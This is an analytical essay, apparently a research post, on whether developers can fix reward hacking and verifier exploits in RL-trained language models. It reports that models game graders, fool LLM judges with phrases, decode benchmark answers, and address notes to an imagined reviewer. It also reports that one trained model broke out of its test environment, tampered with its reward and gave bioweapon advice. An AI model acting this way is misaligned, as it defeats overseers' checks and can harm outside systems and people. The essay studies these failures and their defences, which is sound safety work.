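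Collecting fresh comparisons is also much like regularly reviewing a model's latest attempts, because both can expose an exploit that nobody predicted. Some developers now go further and use human reactions to train coding agents. The Qwen team extracted feedback from 535,737 rounds of conversation between software engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% of the users' messages were negative and 3.5% were positive.

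The team regards users as the most faithful verifiers, and it recorded separately whether each complaint was fair. This precaution is sensible because user feedback can bring back the problems of preference training. An engineer may approve code that only looks right, just as ChatGPT's users approved of flattery.

### A program can be patched exactly

The strongest reason to expect fixes to work better against verifier exploits is that developers can read and correct a verifier written as a program. In *Checking the Checkers*, models given logic puzzles listed the answers one by one instead of finding the general rule. A redesigned checker closed that loophole and kept the gap between the reward and the true score near zero.

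But many verifiers are partly or wholly language models, and patching them seems more like correcting a reward model. In another experiment in that review, researchers retrained a judge on phrases that had fooled it. This prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. A new search then found phrases that fooled the retrained judges 9–31% of the time.

A correct program can also check the wrong thing. Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem. An audit of five Lean benchmarks reported 4,833 faults, including statements that were trivially true or impossible to prove.

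The Qwen team argues that a good verifier should take few resources to run, be faithful to what users want and resist exploitation, and that most methods meet only two of these criteria. Tests take few resources and are fairly robust, but they cover little of what users want. Language-model judges cover more but are easier to exploit, while human experts are faithful and robust but too slow. So exact patching makes the forecast more hopeful mainly for narrow tasks, and less so as developers train models on open-ended work.

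### Exploits are open-ended

A developer can count the words in an answer but has no equivalent measure for the ways a model can cheat on a programming task. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment that already has 26 types of exploit for about 750 coding problems. Models also invent ways of cheating that are hard to anticipate. Rogero cites cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and then tried to find and decode the answers. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times.

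This difference makes the doubtful forecast more likely, though the difference is smaller when the comparison is with flattery, which also has many forms. Also, a loophole does no harm until a model finds it. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, found it harder than expected to get models to learn reward hacking through reinforcement learning. In a study covered by *Checking the Checkers*, researchers planted eight biases in judges, and the models never exploited two of them.

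Broad defences also reduce the need to list every exploit. Removing an environment's internet connection blocks every download, including those from sites the developer doesn't know about. Developers using length control had no comparable defence, because no setting blocks every way an answer can look better than it is.

### Optimisation is getting stronger

Reinforcement learning on hard tasks gives a model far more chances to find a flaw than selecting the best of eight answers does. Models took between 68 and 478 training steps to exploit the planted judge biases, so a 200-step experiment would have made some of those judges look safer than they were.

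Verifiers can also become less reliable as models improve, because better models make more convincing mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one verifier, without a reference answer, rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. In training on medical tasks with a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

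A fixed verifier is therefore unlikely to be reliable, which supports the skeptical argument. That argument is weaker when the verifier also improves, as the results with the strong medical judge suggest.

### Models reason about the grader

A chatbot could learn to pad its answers without any plan to exploit a reward model, because training made long answers more common. But a reasoning model can look for a flaw deliberately, test an exploit within one attempt, and use the same idea on a task it has never seen.

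Rogero quotes Thaman's finding that 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. Thaman thought the models often presented an exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem, so the 72% figure doesn't measure how often they were knowingly dishonest. The April 2025 forum post gives two possible reasons why deliberate hacking became more common. Reinforcement learning may train models to persist and to attend to how a task is scored, and earlier models may have lacked the skill for complicated exploits.

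Explicit reasoning also leaves a written record in which a monitor can find the model's plan, which length bias never did. The record is useful only while the model has no incentive to hide its plans. Anthropic tries to keep this reasoning out of its rewards, but found that it had accidentally trained on it in a fraction of its runs. Deliberate search probably makes exploits harder to prevent, even if it makes some of them easier to notice for now.

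### Cheating can lead to worse behaviour

Padding mostly wastes the reader's time, and flattery can do harm, as the GPT-4o update showed, but learning to exploit verifiers can lead to misconduct well beyond the original task. Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own environments that models had hacked or could hack. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward, and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. None of the released models Anthropic tested in its cybersecurity simulations misbehaved as badly.

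The hopeful argument's standard of "useful products" is therefore too low for some uses. A chatbot that pads 1% of its answers is a minor nuisance, but an agent that attacks another company's systems in 0.01% of its tasks would do so ten times in 100,000 tasks.

On the other hand, the danger gives developers more reason to act. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also exploited a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed training from an earlier version. This avoids the mistake in the goblin episode, where the habit survived in later training data.

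Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both named their training environments as a source of that summer's security incidents. OpenAI introduced alerts that reach its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and an automatic pause if they can't resolve the problem in that time. I doubt that reward hacking in preference-trained models, such as excessive bullet points, ever led a developer to stop a training run.

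Greater effort may not be enough to keep up with reward hacking. In a later assessment of its security incidents, Anthropic says reducing it becomes harder as models advance. Even so, two newer models took a severely harmful action in about 30% of runs of one simulation, down from about 80% for Claude Mythos 5. A 30% rate is still far too high for an agent with access to real systems.

### How much can a few cases show?

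Length, formatting and flattery are only three cases. If the fixes for all three left some of the reward hacking in place, that is weak evidence about how often fixes are incomplete in general. Even if only 37% of fixes were incomplete, all three would be incomplete about 5% of the time.

The three cases also overlap, because the same companies worked on them with similar training methods and sometimes the same preference data. If they amount to only two independent cases, the corresponding figure falls from 37% to 22%.

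Researchers also chose these cases because someone had noticed a problem. The record leaves out biases that developers fixed quietly, which makes past efforts look worse than they were, and biases that nobody has found, which makes those efforts look better. There is no good way to tell which omission is larger.

Including older cases makes the sample larger but less similar to verifier exploits. The cartwheeling cheetah Lambert describes came from a simulator. Rogero includes a pneumonia detector, which wasn't trained with reinforcement learning, that learned to recognise which hospital had taken a scan. Both cases show that systems exploit shortcuts, but they are weak evidence of how well developers can secure a coding environment.

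The evidence on verifiers is narrow too. Of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, and each used one task or a few models. EleutherAI found that Qwen 3 models carried hacking over to new coding problems much less readily than OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, so results from Qwen may understate the problem in other models. But in another study, Qwen models learned to hack after seeing examples and Llama-3.1-8B did not, so Qwen results could also overstate it.

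For these reasons, the history is more useful for identifying the mechanisms that make fixes fail, and it shouldn't be used to estimate a base rate such as "fixes fail 80% of the time". A majority vote fails when the voters share the same errors, whether they are reward models or judges, and a targeted fix can miss problems its designer hasn't identified. Even one historical case would make it reasonable to expect these failures in a new case, provided the same mechanism is at work.

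### What each argument predicts

The hopeful argument suggests that released models should cheat rarely enough on ordinary tasks for customers to keep using them, provided developers use mostly program-based verifiers, review the model's attempts throughout training and return to an earlier version when they find a new exploit. Known exploits should mostly stay closed, although rates of cheating will differ a good deal between companies. Frequent cheating by released models whose developers had taken all these steps would count against this forecast.

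If the skeptical argument is right, a developer who keeps the same verifier while training more capable models for longer should see new exploits, especially on hard tasks and late in training. Adding more language-model judges should delay these exploits by less than the developer would expect from the number of judges. The forecast would look wrong if several generations of models were trained against an unchanged verifier and an independent check found no increase in cheating.

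The two forecasts differ most in practice for agents that can reach real systems. If one successful exploit could cause serious harm, past success in making chatbots good enough to sell is little reason to expect patches alone to be enough. Developers would also need to limit what an agent can do when its training has failed.
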